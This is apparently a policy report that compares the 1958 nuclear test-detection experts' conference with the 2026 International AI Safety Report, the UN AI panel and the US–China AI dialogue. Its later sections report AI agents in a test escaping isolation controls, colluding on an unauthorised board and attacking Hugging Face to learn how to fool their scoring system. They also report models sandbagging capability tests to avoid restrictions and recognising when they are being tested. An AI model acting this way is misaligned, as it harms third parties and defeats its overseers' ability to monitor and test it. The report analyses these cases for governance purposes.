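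According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, Fisk told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's. But they still came from only a few explosions, all in the same place and the same volcanic rock. Two Soviet scientists correctly objected in Pravda that the change in Rainier's magnitude was within the margin of error. In 1960 Wolfgang Panofsky, an American physicist who had taken part in the later technical talks, told Congress that nobody knew how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had. That uncertainty was considerably larger than the change the new data had made, and he thought Americans had probably overemphasised the issue. His criticism did not address the fainter first movement, which American scientists gave more weight.

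### Decoupling: hiding a test in a large cavity

Theoretical work posed a more serious threat to the experts' conclusions. Edward Teller, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, opposed a test ban and asked colleagues to look for ways to cheat on one. Albert Latter, of the RAND Corporation, found a convincing method in January 1959.

An explosion packed tightly underground crushes the surrounding rock and sends out strong seismic waves. Latter calculated that in a big enough cavity the pressure on the walls would be low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less energy would travel outwards. He estimated that this effect, called decoupling, could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 300.

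The Geneva network was meant to perform well at 5 kilotons in ordinary conditions. But a 10-kiloton test in a large enough underground hole would produce the seismic signal of an explosion one 300th the size, or about 33 tons. Even at one kiloton, the network could identify few earthquakes as earthquakes. The hole would have to be a sphere 360 feet (110 metres) across and 3,000 feet (about 900 metres) underground. The tester would need to remove about 690,000 cubic metres of rock to dig it, and would want to keep the work secret.

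Many scientists doubted that a country could do this at a tolerable cost, but they could not fault the theory. Bethe had presented a paper in Geneva arguing that a cavity would not muffle an explosion, but he accepted Latter's reasoning and put the possible factor even higher, at 700. The State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group* lists Penney, Bethe and Latter among the American and British scientists who re-examined the evidence on detection.

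The public heard little of this. The Berkner panel's published findings mention only a factor of "ten or more", an understatement that Jacobson and Stein call grossly misleading. Latter's paper did not come out until December 1959. For most of that year, American sceptics argued in public about earthquake statistics, though their real concern was a theory they could not mention.

### The 1959 working groups

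The Soviet Union eventually agreed to more technical meetings. One working group in 1959 covered high-altitude tests, a gap in the experts' 1958 study. Technical Working Group II, which met from 25 November to 18 December, dealt with underground tests. Fisk and Fedorov again led their delegations.

The Soviet scientists apparently had instructions not to sign anything that made detection look harder than it had in 1958. The Americans had no such orders, but Fisk said they had tried to be "as careful and as conservative as we could", which inclined them to rate detection as harder. In the second week the two sides discovered that the English and Russian versions of the 1958 report differed on the seismographs. Each side had believed the experts recommended instruments like its own.

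They also disagreed about how to calculate a magnitude. The Americans averaged all the readings, and the Soviets left out the extremes. The Soviets concluded from the same explosions that there would be fewer confusing earthquakes than the experts had thought, not more. Informal meetings had settled some of the hardest points in 1958, but this time the Soviets refused them until the final week, and the group broke up with its main disagreements unresolved. The first large experiment on decoupling, with chemical explosives, took place the day before the talks ended.

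By then many of the American scientists had come round to one Soviet argument, that the number of inspections was essentially a political question.

### What the 1963 treaty left out

The Soviet Union abandoned the pause in testing in August 1961 and carried out about 50 tests in three months. The United States resumed testing too, and the Geneva talks ended in January 1962. When Italy and the UK suggested new meetings of scientists that year, the Soviet government rejected the idea.

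American, British and Soviet ministers finally signed a treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. It has no control posts or inspectors, and each country watches the others with its own instruments. France and China refused to join.

The treaty largely banned the kinds of tests for which the experts had good evidence in 1958. They had hundreds of observations of explosions in the air, and later data did not seriously undermine their findings there. For underground tests, which the treaty did not ban, they had extrapolated from the Rainier test. The treaty did ban tests in outer space, although the experts had recommended no method for detecting them. The dispute over inspections on Soviet soil shaped the treaty's limits at least as much as the evidence did, because only underground tests required such inspections.

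The Soviet scientists had always said that detection would get easier, and they were partly right. By 1963 the US government believed it could detect underground explosions from outside the Soviet Union as well as it had once expected to with posts inside the country. But proving that a suspicious event was an explosion remained difficult.

### Did the study help?

The Conference of Experts arguably made a negotiation possible. Jacobson and Stein consider it the first time that governments had given a group of scientists a negotiating task of their own, and call it of "paramount importance" for the talks that followed. Negotiators bargained from its figure of 170 to 180 posts for three years. Scoville writes that many American delegates arrived suspecting that the Soviets wanted a ban they could secretly break, and that everyone he discussed it with on the Western side left thinking otherwise.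 Soviet and public pressure might have brought about talks without the conference, but Eisenhower would have found it harder to justify them to the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which were reluctant even with an agreed report.

The case against the study is that the experts presented political choices as technical findings. The 5-kiloton level was one such choice, and the compromise on seismic signals was partly political too. Robert Gilpin, a political scientist who wrote about the talks in 1962, thought the American scientists never realised they were being as political as their Soviet colleagues. Because the report gave a firm number that the experts had extrapolated from one explosion, three months of new data could make the whole agreement look like a mistake.

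Both judgements seem right, because they concern different parts of the report. The finding that a control system was feasible led to the talks. The precise figures for underground tests gave negotiators something to bargain over, but they were also the part most likely to change. They would have been less fragile if the experts had stated that the 5-kiloton level was a choice for governments, and had given the number of posts and inspections that other levels would need. It would also have helped if the governments had agreed beforehand on how to revise the findings. In March 1959 the negotiators agreed to review the control system, but only once a treaty had been in force for two years, and that treaty never took effect.

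Seven features made the study usable in spite of these faults, and a reader can look for each of them in another study:

1. Both governments asked for it, in writing, before it began.
2. Each side chose its own experts, and the two sides had equal standing.
3. The experts had one question, which negotiators needed to have answered, and left it to governments to decide whether to stop testing.
4. Scientists from both sides tested each other's evidence and sometimes changed their position because of it.
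5. Both delegations adopted a single text, with no competing versions.
6. The text contained figures that negotiators could put into a treaty, such as the number of posts and the size of explosion they could identify.
7. Both leaders publicly accepted the findings, in this case within nine days of the end of the conference.

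## Other official sources of shared findings: the UN panel, the US–China dialogue and national institutes

China's government wants the United Nations to lead on AI governance. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI but has agreed to talk to Beijing directly. The UN Scientific Panel published its first assessment in July 2026. In September the two governments agreed on the US–China AI dialogue and an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Both countries also have bodies that test AI models. Any of these could in principle provide shared technical findings, but none has done so yet.

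| Source | Who chooses the experts | What it produces | Beijing's position | Washington's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | UN General Assembly | Annual public assessments and shorter briefs | Supports the panel; no known endorsement of specific findings | Attends the UN's AI talks at working level; no known endorsement |
| US–China AI dialogue | Nobody, as neither side has announced an expert group | Talks between officials and, eventually, warnings of incidents | Accepts it | Accepts it |
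| National testing bodies | Each body hires its own | Test results, many of them unpublished | Has its own testers | Has its own testers |

### The UN Scientific Panel

A UN advisory body proposed the panel in September 2024, together with a regular policy meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), and appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026.

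The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists two Chinese and two American nationals. The Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute, and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business and directs the research institute Zhejiang Lab. But eight of the panel's 40 members hold posts at universities in the United States, six of them listed under other nationalities, and three more work for Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft, while only Song and Wang appear to work in China.

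Neither of the two Chinese scientists on the UN panel is among the Report's four mainland contributors. They have a larger role than Yi Zeng, China's nominee to the Report's Expert Advisory Panel, because the UN panel's members write its assessment themselves. Their authorship makes the findings harder to dismiss as foreign, although it does not commit Beijing to them.

The UN panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven domains, which include the science of AI, economics, the environment, human rights and child safety. The panel's report covers both benefits and risks. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report is narrower and leaves out several of these subjects.

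A negotiator worried about a serious accident would still find some useful material in the UN text. Tanner and colleagues highlight its finding that the length of software task AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. The panel also warns that models may recognise when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. However, the panel published only a few months after its first meeting, and it lists chemical and biological misuse among the gaps in its evidence. The Report covers such misuse in much more detail.

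Neither assessment covers military AI, which Fudan University says is outside the UN panel's mandate. So two governments that wanted shared findings on how often AI systems misidentify targets, for example, would not find them in either.

### How the two governments have received it

Beijing clearly supports the panel as an institution. On 28 September, a journalist asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, whether talks with Washington were a sufficient framework for governing AI. Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel and said that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

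Chinese state media were also more open about the panel's warnings than China Daily had been about the Report in February. Xinhua's article on the preliminary report quoted Bengio as saying that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause "catastrophic harm". Quoting him does not show that the Chinese government accepts the panel's findings, and no Chinese ministry appears to have adopted any part of the panel's text as its own view.

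The United States is less enthusiastic. It sent a White House science adviser, Katie Strickland, to speak at the Geneva dialogue. Tanner and colleagues report that she emphasised adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. The EU's representative spoke instead of the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. Strickland works for Michael Kratsios, who opposes global governance of AI.

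The panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise its evidence. This ought to reduce American objections, but the Report makes no policy recommendations either, and the United States still dropped off the list of countries backing it. Some of the panel's findings may also be unwelcome in Washington. The panel reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%, and it treats such concentration as a problem. An American official could easily read that as an argument for constraining American companies.

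### Two assessments with the same chair

Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Because he holds both positions, he can stop the two texts from accidentally contradicting each other, as the English and Russian versions of the 1958 report did.

The disadvantage is that agreement between the two assessments is weaker evidence than it seems. The UN panel's argument that clear evidence may come too late to act on is very close to the Report's "evidence dilemma". The panel's other members may have reached the same view on their own, but a sceptic could fairly count the two assessments as one opinion. An official who distrusts Bengio also has a reason to discount both.

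Some published criticism supports keeping the two apart. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator, identified two needs, political realism for governments and independence for scientists, and one text can hardly satisfy both. Soon after the preliminary report came out, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors published a critique in Tech Policy Press, which Tanner and colleagues include in their reading list. Its title states that the report "does not establish its independence". If more people came to share that criticism, a separate assessment would be a useful fallback.

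The UN panel's future is also uncertain. It has a three-year remit, and the Global Dialogue, its main audience, currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Fudan University lists the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation, among the panel's donors, but not the American or Chinese government. If Bengio merged the Report into the panel, the Report's survival would depend on decisions in the General Assembly. Keeping both, however, leaves officials with two long documents to read on overlapping subjects.

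The overlap between the two texts could be convenient for negotiators. If a finding appears in both, a Chinese delegate could cite the UN version and an American delegate could cite whichever version Washington objects to less.

### What the two governments agreed in September

Trump and Xi first agreed to hold official talks on AI during Trump's visit to China in May 2026. The last such talks were in May 2024, and the agreement promised to end this two-year freeze, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter aisafetychina. In *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel wrote that details were scant, trust was low, and earlier efforts had turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or failed because of unrelated disputes.

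Preparations sped up before the leaders' next meeting. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China stand on AI safety* reports that Kratsios met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, on the sidelines of a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where both countries signed principles on emerging technologies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng then discussed AI during trade talks in the United States. The newspaper Securities Times (2026) reported on 24 September that the Chinese Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue between the two sides. The official accounts give very little detail about the discussions. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes them as "candid, in-depth and constructive".

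Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and both governments published lists of what they had agreed. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House fact sheet announces a dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI.

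The Chinese wording appears in a picture caption in an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri (2026) for the Chinese business magazine Caixin. It gives the same subject and month and also includes a channel for incidents, but it says "artificial intelligence" throughout. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the leaders agreed on the American term. The difference could matter if an incident involved an ordinary chatbot, because one side could later say that it was not "super intelligence" and did not count.

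Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

The two governments could borrow existing definitions of AI incidents. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise mentioned the OECD's classification of AI incidents and California's law on reporting serious incidents. The California law covers four categories of risk and draws partly on the Report, and California and New York have coordinated their definitions. An American delegation could therefore propose a definition from American law that is partly based on the Report without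 mentioning it.

One incident may help explain the channel. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary that a Chinese technology site reposted from a social media account, recounts a CNN story of 18 September. According to this account, an American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot in the spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American aircraft had taken off and a boarding operation was under way when a senior analyst realised that the report was baseless.

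The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. The commentary links the story to the channel only because of its timing, and neither government has linked the two. If the account is accurate, it describes an obvious use for an incident channel, in a field that neither the Report nor the UN panel covers.

The agreement also held despite a dispute over technology. According to the same commentary, on 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. Chinese officials responded to the accusation but still attended the talks. The American trade representative said chip export controls were not on the agenda.

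### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, nine days before the next meeting between Trump and Xi, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. He wanted it to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

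This was an expectation rather than a commitment. Bessent spoke of practices, meaning how each side tests its models, and did not offer to share results. Still, neither government has said anything else about the dialogue that comes as close to the Report's subject.

In an editorial two days later, China Daily supported the dialogue but accused the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. Some Chinese officials may treat progress on safety as something to trade for chips, though an editorial is weak evidence of that.

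Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The meeting lasted about an hour and left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The official account on the Chinese government's website, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not mention military AI, the exchange of testing practices, or experts.

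Trump told reporters that he and Xi both saw safety measures, at least minimal ones, as positive. When a reporter asked what minimal measures would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (*Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

The most specific claim came afterwards, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. The only public source for the understanding is therefore one American official, although Xi's broader remark about human control is consistent with it.

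Its scope is also uncertain. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Bessent also said AI should not independently authorise major military operations, which is much narrower than "any military decisions". A missile defence system that fires automatically would break the broader rule but perhaps not the narrower one. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there was still a lack of concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Scientists could help develop them.

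The November session of the dialogue seems to have been separate from the leaders' meeting. Abiri's piece, published in Caixin on 24 November, still described the session as planned for later that month. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave the date as 27 November. No other outlet seems to have confirmed that date, and neither government appears to have announced that the session took place.

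### No place yet for scientists

Neither government has mentioned a joint expert group or said that the dialogue will use the Report, the UN panel's assessment or any other scientific text. The dialogue's leaders are a treasury secretary and a vice premier who also run the trade talks. They can make decisions and keep AI on the agenda when other disputes flare up, but they have no particular expertise in how models behave. They may have technical advisers whom neither side has named.

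The US and Chinese governments have reversed the order of 1958, when the scientists met before the diplomats. Their leaders have announced a channel for AI incidents before anyone has agreed what counts as one or how to recognise it. Starting with politics is not necessarily a mistake, because officials who had already talked could give a group of experts clearer guidance than Washington gave Fisk's delegation in 1958.

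Unofficial talks partly fill the gap. Academics and former officials from both countries meet in what diplomats call Track II dialogues, without authority to make commitments. One of the longest-running on AI and national security brings together the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes it as resting on "mutual interest, not mutual trust", and says it can explore new issues before governments have settled their positions. The Oxford paper *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* looks for subjects on which American and Chinese positions already overlap, on the premise that talks are more likely to make progress if they start there.

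These participants know the science and, in many cases, each other. But the two governments did not commission their work and have not promised to accept it. The simplest change would be for Bessent and He to ask each side to name a few scientists and give them one question, such as which signs show that a model is acting outside its operators' control. Kratsios and Yin, who have already met, run the offices that could most naturally choose the scientists. Kratsios opposes global governance, but that would not obviously rule out such a group, because only two governments would be behind it.

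### What each country's testers could exchange

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tests mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and announced more agreements in May 2026. The executive order that Trump signed in June may have created a second route for government access to models. According to Tanner and colleagues, it asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether this scheme would connect with CAISI's testing.

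Bessent's Treasury, which would discuss testing practices with China, now also has a leading part in the American early-access scheme. But most of the published American experience of testing is at CAISI, and without its staff taking part, an exchange of practices could remain very general.

UK AISI also tests models, but it cannot speak for Washington, and its results would be a British contribution to any US–China exchange.

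In China, several institutions do this work instead of one central body. CnAISDA does not appear to have run its own tests, but members such as CAICT could. In July 2026 CAICT launched an initiative in Geneva for organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. Chinese researchers have also published tests, such as SALAD-Bench, that American testers could use without needing permission.

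The official accounts of the dialogue mention no joint tests and no results that either country shared with the other. Bessent's speech suggests that even the exchange of practices had not begun by 10 November. The American government ran CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek's models on its own, so they are not an exchange either.

The two sides also have unequal access to each other's models. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so American testers can run them with the safeguards removed, but most leading American models are closed, and Chinese testers can at best study the public versions. Beijing would therefore learn more than Washington from an exchange of results, which would probably make American officials hesitate. Both sides would also worry that detailed results on biological weapons or hacking might show the other how to get dangerous help from a model.

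Methods are less sensitive than results, and agreeing on them first would prevent some later arguments. AI testers could easily repeat the 1959 dispute over how to average seismic readings, because a model's score can depend on how many attempts it gets and which tools it can use. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could each run the same published test on the same open-weight model, such as one of Alibaba's, and compare scores. Neither would have to reveal secrets, and any large difference would show them which part of the method to settle first.

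## Whether the Report could serve both governments in an AI crisis

In the first days of an AI emergency, the 2026 edition of the Report could give American and Chinese officials a common description of the danger. They could not learn from it what had happened, and it offers little help with checking whether the other side later keeps its promises. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test, and the Report can be judged against that incident.

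### The Report beside the 1958 study

The table compares the 2026 edition with the 1958 Conference of Experts. The last column lists who could bring the Report closer to the 1958 model.

| Feature | Conference of Experts, 1958 | The Report, 2026 edition | Who could close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | An exchange of letters between two leaders | An agreement among 30 nations in 2023 | Both governments |
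| Experts | Official delegations of equal standing | Independent writers whom the Chair selects | The Chair, in part |
| Question | Can anyone detect violations of a test ban? | What can general-purpose AI do, what are the risks, and how can people manage them? | The Chair |
| Evidence | Measurements that both sides checked | Published research | Developers and testing bodies |
| Text | One text that both delegations accepted | A text on which the Chair has the final say | Both governments |
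| Figures for a treaty | Number of control posts, size of explosion | None designed for a treaty | Nobody yet |
| Link to negotiations | Talks opened ten weeks later | None | Both governments |

The Report's mandate from China and the United States is weaker than their participation suggests. Both nominated a reviewer for the first full edition, but they did so as two of about thirty governments, and neither promised the other anything. Before the 1958 Geneva talks on detecting nuclear tests, by contrast, Eisenhower and Khrushchev had exchanged letters, which made the experts' findings awkward for either leader to ignore.

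The difference in evidence probably matters more than the difference in authorship. In Geneva, Western scientists checked the Soviet delegation's optimistic figures against their own measurements, and the Soviets gave way. The Report offers no comparable way to settle a disputed claim, because it summarises published research and carries no power to make anyone hand over data. For example, the Report states that an attacker used AI to automate 80–90% of the effort in one intrusion, but that figure comes from a single AI developer describing the misuse of its own models. The Report also notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything outsiders can study.

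Because the Report's text belongs to the Chair, no government can hold it up, which is an advantage in an emergency. But the delegations of 1958 had to agree on their text, and in informal meetings each side learnt what the other would accept. The diplomats who followed could build on that. Governments send their comments on the Report's draft to a secretariat in London and Montreal, so Chinese officials don't learn from them what American officials would accept.

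The easiest gap to close is the lack of a narrow question. The Report is a survey of more than 200 pages organised around the three questions in the table, and a negotiator could not settle any of them. Bengio could devote a Key Update to a narrower question. The second Key Update covered a narrower subject, but it was still a survey.

### Could either side check a limit?

The experts of 1958 had to judge whether cheating could be detected. A negotiator on AI would ask the same question. The 2026 edition contains most of an answer, spread across several chapters, although it was not written to provide one. The answer depends on what the two governments agree to limit.

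Suppose the two governments agreed to ban any model with some dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack from start to finish. Inspectors would have to test for that ability, and Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and what they do in use. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions, and a treaty limit would be such a restriction. Results also vary with who does the testing, and testers with limited access or resources often miss faults, so a clean result proves little. In 1958 the Western scientists feared that a government might rewire a seismograph, but AI tests could give wrong results even if both governments were honest.

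Compliance with a limit on computing power would be easier to measure. Some rules already apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. However, developers can now improve results by giving a finished model more computing power each time it answers, so a limit on training alone would miss part of the gain. The Report lists methods for verifying which processes are running on a set of chips, which is the closest thing it contains to a control post. It also says that these methods cannot detect every kind of threat and that some need specialised hardware.

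The two governments might instead agree to hold their companies to published promises. Twelve companies had safety frameworks by the end of 2025, but Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of whether the companies follow them, and few explicit numerical thresholds for risk. There is also no established way to validate a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable. One study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly.

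Loss of control is the hardest case. The writers say it is difficult to tell how capable a model must be before it is dangerous enough to require compulsory measures. Even if governments agreed on a threshold, testers might not know when a model had crossed it, because abilities can combine in ways researchers do not yet understand.

On evidence up to the end of November 2025, the answer is mostly no. That answer is less encouraging than the qualified yes of 1958, but it could still keep negotiators from writing a promise that neither side can verify. It would also be harder to discredit than the 1958 figures for underground tests, because the Report makes no claim as firm as those.

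### Relevance, credibility and fairness

David Cash, Ronald Mitchell, William Clark and colleagues studied why some scientific assessments of environmental problems influenced policy while many others did not. They found that an assessment tends to have influence when its users think it relevant to their decisions (salience), scientifically sound (credibility) and fairly produced (legitimacy). Each user judges this separately, so the same report can influence one government but not another.

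The 2026 edition does best on relevance. It covers dangers that Chinese regulators have listed themselves, and it describes what leading American developers say they will do if their models become dangerous, which Chinese officials would want to know in a crisis. OpenAI's framework, for instance, calls for halting further development at the "critical" level until safeguards meet a set standard. American officials would find little about Chinese companies' promises, but the chapters on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons match CAISI's priorities. Washington needs a public summary less than Beijing does because it has its own classified results.

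Scientists of standing in both countries worked on the edition, and no official in either capital appears to have publicly called a particular finding wrong. Its credibility in Beijing would be weakened most by how much of the evidence comes from American companies. The intrusion with the 80–90% figure is an example. The Report attributes it only to a "threat actor". The news site Transformer reports that Bengio, in an interview about the Report, pointed to what appears to be the same case. Transformer describes it as allegedly the work of a Chinese state-sponsored group. A Chinese official could accept the Report's wording but would have to reject Transformer's description. The Report's careful wording helps here, because the finding about what AI can do holds whoever the attacker was.

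The Report's weakest point with both governments is whether they would see it as fair. Beijing could object to its British sponsorship and mostly Western authors. Washington would find it hard to complain that it wasn't consulted, because it commented on the drafts. But Trump's officials could still see the Report as unfair, because they distrust almost all international bodies.

Cash and his colleagues also found that trying to strengthen one of these qualities can weaken another. For example, if governments had to approve the Report line by line, officials would probably think it fairer, but the delay would make it less relevant in a crisis, and scientists might suspect that diplomats had softened the findings.

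### The week of the Hugging Face disclosure

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills internally, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the models got round the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of both companies' systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not find out until a week later.

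An official in either capital who opened the February 2026 edition that week would have found terms for most of this. "Reward hacking" means finding a shortcut that scores well on a test without doing what the testers intended. "Oversight evasion" means getting around or disabling monitoring. The Report also sets out three conditions for a loss of control: the system has sufficient capabilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Two delegations that went through these conditions one by one would probably agree on more of them than if they began by arguing about blame.

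Each side would have found the edition useful for a different argument. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, to analyse the attack because leading American models, unable to tell a defender from an attacker, had declined to help. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who took this as proof of the value of openness. Bengio and colleagues had warned in the edition, five months earlier, that overly strict safeguards on cybersecurity questions can hamper defenders. A Chinese official could have cited that passage, and an American official could have answered with the chapter on how easily users can strip the safeguards from open models.

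Both officials would also have read statements that were out of date by July 2026. The February edition said that nobody had reported a real-world cyberattack carried out autonomously from start to finish. It described agents that lost track of long tasks and failed to recover from simple errors. It listed collusion between agents as a possible problem, with little evidence from systems in use. It also said that when models did try to undermine oversight, they usually failed in basic ways or their operators caught them. In July, hundreds of agents worked together for days and nobody at OpenAI noticed. The February edition had summarised the research of 2025 accurately, but an official who relied on it in July would have underestimated the danger.

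The two delegations might still have disagreed about whether this was a loss of control. Under the February edition's definition it was not, because OpenAI regained control. *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, reports that some Chinese commentators immediately described the case as American AI losing control. They were using the term in its broader Chinese sense. If both delegations had agreed to use the Report's definition, they would have seen where the misunderstanding lay.

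### What the Report could not have told them

The urgent questions for officials that week would have been whose agents these were, whether they were still running, and who else they had attacked. No research survey could have answered them. Between 16 and 21 July, the public did not know that the agents came from OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the attackers had also compromised credentials on four other platforms, which OpenAI disclosed only in a later update.

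Hugging Face is an American company, so the incident did not become a dispute between governments. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might reasonably have suspected an American intelligence agency. Chinese officials could have learned from the February edition that such an accident was conceivable, but not that one had occurred. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is meant for such cases. But even with a working channel, the US government could not have warned Beijing during the attack, because OpenAI had not yet noticed it.

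A Key Update would have come too late for that week. OpenAI published its main technical account on 26 August, the same day as outside accounts from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The two full editions of the Report were published eight or nine weeks after the last evidence they covered. At that pace, a supplement on the incident would have appeared in late October. A Key Update is shorter and seems to go through a lighter process. Bengio lists 13 writers for the second one, along with the senior advisers and the Expert Advisory Panel, but none of the companies and civil society groups that reviewed the 2026 edition. An update might therefore just have been possible by late September, in time for the meeting between Trump and Xi in Washington. That date is an estimate. No such update seems to have appeared by early October.

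Publishing sooner would have been risky. Early accounts, including The Decoder's, said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. But Forlini reports that METR and Redwood later concluded that the agents could already produce answers that way and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could fool it. A supplement in early August would probably have given the wrong motive, and its critics would have had an argument like the one over seismic data in 1959. Bengio could have published a short note in his own name within days, much as he added one about OpenAI's o3 to the 2025 edition, but it would have carried only his authority.

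### Whose account would a Chinese official have had to trust?

For the first few days, information about the incident came from Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face published its own analysis on 29 July. As the victim, it had little reason to protect OpenAI, and Forlini found its account more technical than OpenAI's, with lines of code and evidence from its systems. But Hugging Face could describe only what the agents did to it, not why they did it or what OpenAI knew.

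The outside investigation was serious, but OpenAI set its terms. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions. OpenAI had said in July that their assessment would inform its own technical report, so the two documents are not fully independent.

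METR itself wants more than this for serious incidents. According to The Decoder, it argues that outside investigators should be able to run the models involved, reconstruct what happened from complete records, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months but suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

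A suspicious official in Beijing could find reasons to doubt all of it. OpenAI chose the investigators and the dates. METR belongs to a consortium that the US government's standards agency set up. OpenAI has also accused Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities. Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that Beijing calls such claims groundless. American agencies made the same accusation in September and named the developer of GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face had used in its defence.

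On the other hand, OpenAI was admitting to something damaging, which made its account easier to believe. OpenAI and METR both published their reports in Chinese. Three days later Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, ran an article that ChinaTalk says drew heavily on both. The article presented the facts as established and discussed how to detect such behaviour in time. No Chinese government newspaper is known to have given the Report's findings on loss of control as warm a reception, though the article does not amount to official acceptance.

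The Report could have added little to this trust. Its writers have no right to see a company's records, so they would have had to cite OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR like everyone else. OpenAI and Hugging Face had reviewed the draft of the 2026 edition, but companies that review a draft don't have to open their records to the writers.

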